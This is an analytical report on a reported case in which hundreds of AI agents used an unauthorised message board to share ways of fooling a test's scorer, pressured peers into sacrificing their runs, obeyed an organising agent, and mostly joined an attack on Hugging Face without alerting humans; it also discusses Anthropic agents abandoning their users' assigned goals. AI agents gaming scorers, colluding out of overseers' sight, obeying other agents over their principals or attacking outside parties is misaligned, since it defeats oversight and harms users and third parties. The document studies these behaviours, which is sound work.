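Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for having already seen an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so some of them may have given up a pass they could have had. But their motives depend on what they believed, and an agent that believes its score is lost is in much the same position as the agents in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, who lose nothing by helping.

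One volunteer had a very large budget of work left and worried that stopping early would throw away its chance. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another volunteer agreed to run an experiment, then tried to delay it for two hours. A third agent reminded it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. The volunteer seems to have gone ahead, although Wijk and colleagues could not confirm this.

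The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment made the opposite choice. Its answer included such an experiment until minutes before it submitted, when it took the experiment out. It estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases, and that the risk of spoiling the agent's own result might be above 20%. The agent cared about its own score, but it also judged that the group would gain little, so an agent that gave real weight to its peers could have made the same choice.

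### Four explanations for the help

Self-interest explains much of the cooperation. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task gains from any general way of fooling the scorer, so working with hundreds of others to find one could be the best use of its time. The tags for scorer information and task solutions fit this account.

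Self-interest fits the pattern of sharing less well. In a group of 1,200, a purely self-interested agent does best by reading the board and contributing little, as the individually rewarded agents in the number task learned to do. An agent that expects to be gone before a result arrives can't gain from the result or from any favour in return. An agent that believes its score is lost has no self-interested reason to help rather than stop.

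OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to generalisation from multi-agent training. It trains its frontier models to start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them through a dedicated tool. OpenAI believes that its models learned from this training that collaborating with other agents is beneficial, and then collaborated even where no such tool existed. Improvised channels first appeared in rare cases during training, which then reinforced them. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

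This account explains why agents used the board so readily and knew how to divide up work, but not why some of them gave up their own runs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the agents in its multi-agent training received a shared reward, separate rewards or, like Kimi's frozen subagents, no reward.

**A shared reward** would fill that gap. Suppose that each of n agents has a task of its own and solves it with probability p, and that all of them receive the number of tasks the group solves. One agent abandons its task to find something out, which raises each teammate's chance by d. The expected reward changes by

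(n − 1)d − p

so the sacrifice pays when d is greater than p/(n − 1). With five agents that each succeed 20% of the time, it pays if it raises every teammate's chance by more than 5 percentage points. If the agent's own task is nearly impossible, with p at 2%, half a point is enough.

Agents trained in this way would volunteer most readily when their own prospects were poor and many others could benefit, which is when the volunteers in July did so. The reluctant agent that finally agreed to its experiment reasoned, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". Pursuing a group total would also explain why agents recruited others, and why some recruiters pressed hard for other agents to end their own runs. An agent that cared about each peer would have had a reason to hold back, but a group total doesn't reflect which member bears the loss.

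The evidence for a shared reward is indirect. OpenAI used team rewards for its Dota 2 and hide-and-seek agents, but that was years earlier and with very different systems. An agent could also work out that a sacrifice helps the group without ever having been rewarded for making one. Even if a shared reward shaped these agents, it did not apply during the test, so their behaviour would be a carry-over from training. Tennant and colleagues' model kept cooperating when this no longer raised the total, which shows on a very small scale that such carry-over can happen.

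An agent may also give up its own score simply because it obeys other agents, without weighing anyone's benefit. A single agent, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], organised much of the work on the board. Of 30 agents that they sampled at random, 9 had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents that had little budget left. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken such requests as instructions, and one volunteer reasoned, "We should obey collective." Training subagents on the lead's result, as M-GRPO does, can produce this tendency to obey.

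Agents that sacrifice out of obedience should do so in response to pressure and explicit orders, while agents that care about the group's total should decide by their own estimate of how much the others will gain. The records contain both patterns. Some volunteers acted after a recruiter pushed them, but the earliest ran their experiments without being assigned, soon after another agent suggested the idea. The agent that withdrew acted on its own estimate. The board held more than a thousand agents with different histories, so several explanations may be true of different agents, or of the same agent at different times.

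#### Concern for peers and for everyone else

Some agents may also have valued their peers' success for its own sake. The agents often called their actions altruistic, some helped others whose tasks were unrelated to their own, and one worried that it would be unfair to keep a discovery to itself when other agents had deadlines. But they were helping each other get a passing score on a test, which is a limited measure of how another agent is faring, and the pressure on reluctant volunteers shows little regard for individual peers.

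The agents' concern also did not extend beyond the group. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was wrong or outside their task, but more than 90% of those active on the board joined in. A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would manipulate a real person. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents in about 1,300 transcripts that considered alerting a human, but none did. In hide-and-seek, researchers deliberately trained the same combination of cooperation within a team and conflict outside it.

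The agents' words are also hard to attribute to any reward. Language models first learn from human text, which contains many examples of comradeship and sacrifice, and the agents could have learned both the language and the behaviour from it.

### Anthropic's experiments

In August 2026 Anthropic published experiments on how its own models coordinate. In one, several agents received conflicting instructions about a shared codebase. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 handled this much better than earlier models. They worked out that the other agents were not hostile and agreed to hold a tournament, which the best-performing version of the program would win. A version written in Rust won, and the losing agents handed over the codebase, giving up what their users had asked for.

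Like OpenAI's volunteers, the losing agents gave up their assigned goals for the sake of an arrangement with their peers. But Anthropic's agents had negotiated a rule under which any of them might have won. An agent that cared only about its own task could accept that rule, since continued fighting over the codebase might have left it with nothing. Some of OpenAI's volunteers gave up their runs with no prospect of winning anything, and Anthropic's agents did not show the same eagerness to join a collective and work for it.

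Training may not explain this difference, because the agents' situations also differed. Anthropic's agents began with goals that could not all be achieved, while most of the OpenAI agents on the board faced the same obstacle and could all use the same solution. It is also unclear how far Anthropic trained its models to cooperate. A cleaner comparison would test one model, saved before and after its multi-agent training, on the same separately scored tasks, with a way for agents to exchange messages. The experimenter would vary whether an agent still had a chance of passing and whether another agent asked it to help.
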